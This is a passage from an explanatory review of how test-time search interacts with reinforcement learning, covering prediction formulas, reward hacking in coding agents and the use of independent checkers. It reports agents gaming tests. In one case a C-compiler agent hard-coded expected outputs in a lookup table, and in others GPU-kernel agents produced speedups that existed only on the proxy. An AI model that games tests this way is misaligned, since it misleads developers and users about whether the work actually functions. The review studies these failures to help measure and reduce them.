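where α and β are fitted constants. They set β to 0.6 for the math problems and 1 for a science benchmark and a test of following instructions. Across four benchmarks, the rule predicted the trained model's success rate with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. It did better than several other ways of choosing the original model's budget. However, simply using the original model's most likely answer as the prediction did about as well, so the evidence for this particular formula is weak. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts, or 256 on the hardest benchmark, the average error rose to 5.0 points, and on that benchmark it was 12.5.

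The broader finding is more convincing than the formula, and Sun and colleagues cite other work that supports it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that a sampling method with no training could approach or beat trained models on several reasoning benchmarks. *ProRL* (2025), however, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks that the original model failed even with many attempts. Sun and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds and lengths of training they tested.

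These results suggest that training and search partly substitute for each other. They also suggest that the trained model may not be the better starting point for a developer with an exact checker and a large budget. The trained model finds common solutions sooner, but the original model may still produce some solutions that training has made too rare to find.

### More search and reward hacking in coding agents

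Developers often train coding agents on tasks with automatic tests, and test-time search then selects programs by their test results. The tests usually differ between the two stages, but the kind of reward is the same. Training can make an agent more likely to exploit that kind of reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% in a separate benchmark by Thaman (2026). If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one exploit in sixteen attempts would be 9% at the lower rate and 91% at the higher one.

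Many of the programs that pass the tests can be exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on a flawed reward and measured how often programs passed the visible tests by cheating. The cheating carried over to other programming benchmarks, though less often to harder problems. A search that relies on the same visible tests can't separate these programs from programs that solve the problem.

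*SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on what happens as search continues. It has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate how well a program works.

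Agents built on models including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests, but longer search did not reliably close the gap. In several settings the gap grew, especially in the worst tenth of runs. When the search kept the best program so far, the typical gap changed less as the search ran longer, but it remained above zero. No search method was consistently best across agents.

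One run shows how selection can make the outcome worse. An agent had to write a C compiler, and a tree search chose which versions to develop further. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a lookup table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

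Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the features failed when used together. A database program might support joining tables and grouping rows but fail on queries that did both. The gap therefore includes a lot of incomplete work as well as cheating.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents using three models from late 2025 spent 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels. The proxy was each kernel's speed in isolation, and the true measure was whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a proxy improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. The growing gap doesn't mean that real performance fell, since a kernel can be faster in isolation and make no difference to the whole model. But later steps produced many apparent improvements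 that users would not notice.

Asking the model to review its own search for signs of exploitation had mixed effects. On the GPU tasks, two ways of triggering the review cut the share of misleading improvements from 78.5% to around 60%, while two others didn't reduce it. On a set of algorithm design problems, a review after each new best score raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

There is less evidence on longer reasoning than on more attempts. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in models fine-tuned on data with a small share of reward hacking. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened internal signals associated with hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models. These signals do not measure how often the models actually exploited the reward.

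More capable models don't necessarily hack more. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* no significant overall trend in hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that hacking may only have moved to harder tasks. *SpecBench* also found smaller gaps in stronger models. Neither comparison holds the model fixed while increasing test-time compute, so they don't contradict the results on longer search.

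### Search with a different checker

Search can also correct errors that training introduced, if it uses a more accurate score than the training reward. Suppose a reward model scores confident wrong answers above correct ones, and a policy trained against it gives such a wrong answer 60% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time. Best-of-8 with the same reward model returns a correct answer only if all eight samples are correct, which happens 0.07% of the time. With an exact checker, one correct sample is enough, so best-of-8 returns a correct answer 98% of the time.

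A reward model that ranks every response correctly is more dependable in search than in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, it can be worse than a less accurate model, because reinforcement learning depends on more than the order of the scores.

A checker doesn't have to be exact to help, but its errors should differ from those of the training reward. The combined-divergence formula can be extended to two scores. If the training reward and the search score are jointly normal with correlation ρ under the original model, the extra term shrinks in proportion:

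KL(π_search ‖ π_original) = K_N + β²/2 + ρ · β · a_N

With β = 2 and N = 16, the total is 7.4 nats if the two scores are identical, 5.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and 3.8 if they are uncorrelated. If the correlation is negative, search partly reverses the shift that training produced. The correlation between the scores' errors matters more than the correlation between the scores themselves, since two accurate scores should agree about good responses. Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons may share many errors.

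Adding tests is a practical way to get a more independent check. Zhao and colleagues showed agents additional tests that combined features. On one database task, the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Any test the agent can see becomes part of the proxy, so a developer still needs other tests that are used in neither training nor search.

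Even with an exact checker, search can only return answers that the policy generates. If training has reduced the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 0.1%, best-of-8 finds one less than 1% of the time. Searching with the original model or an earlier checkpoint may then work better than drawing more samples from the final one.
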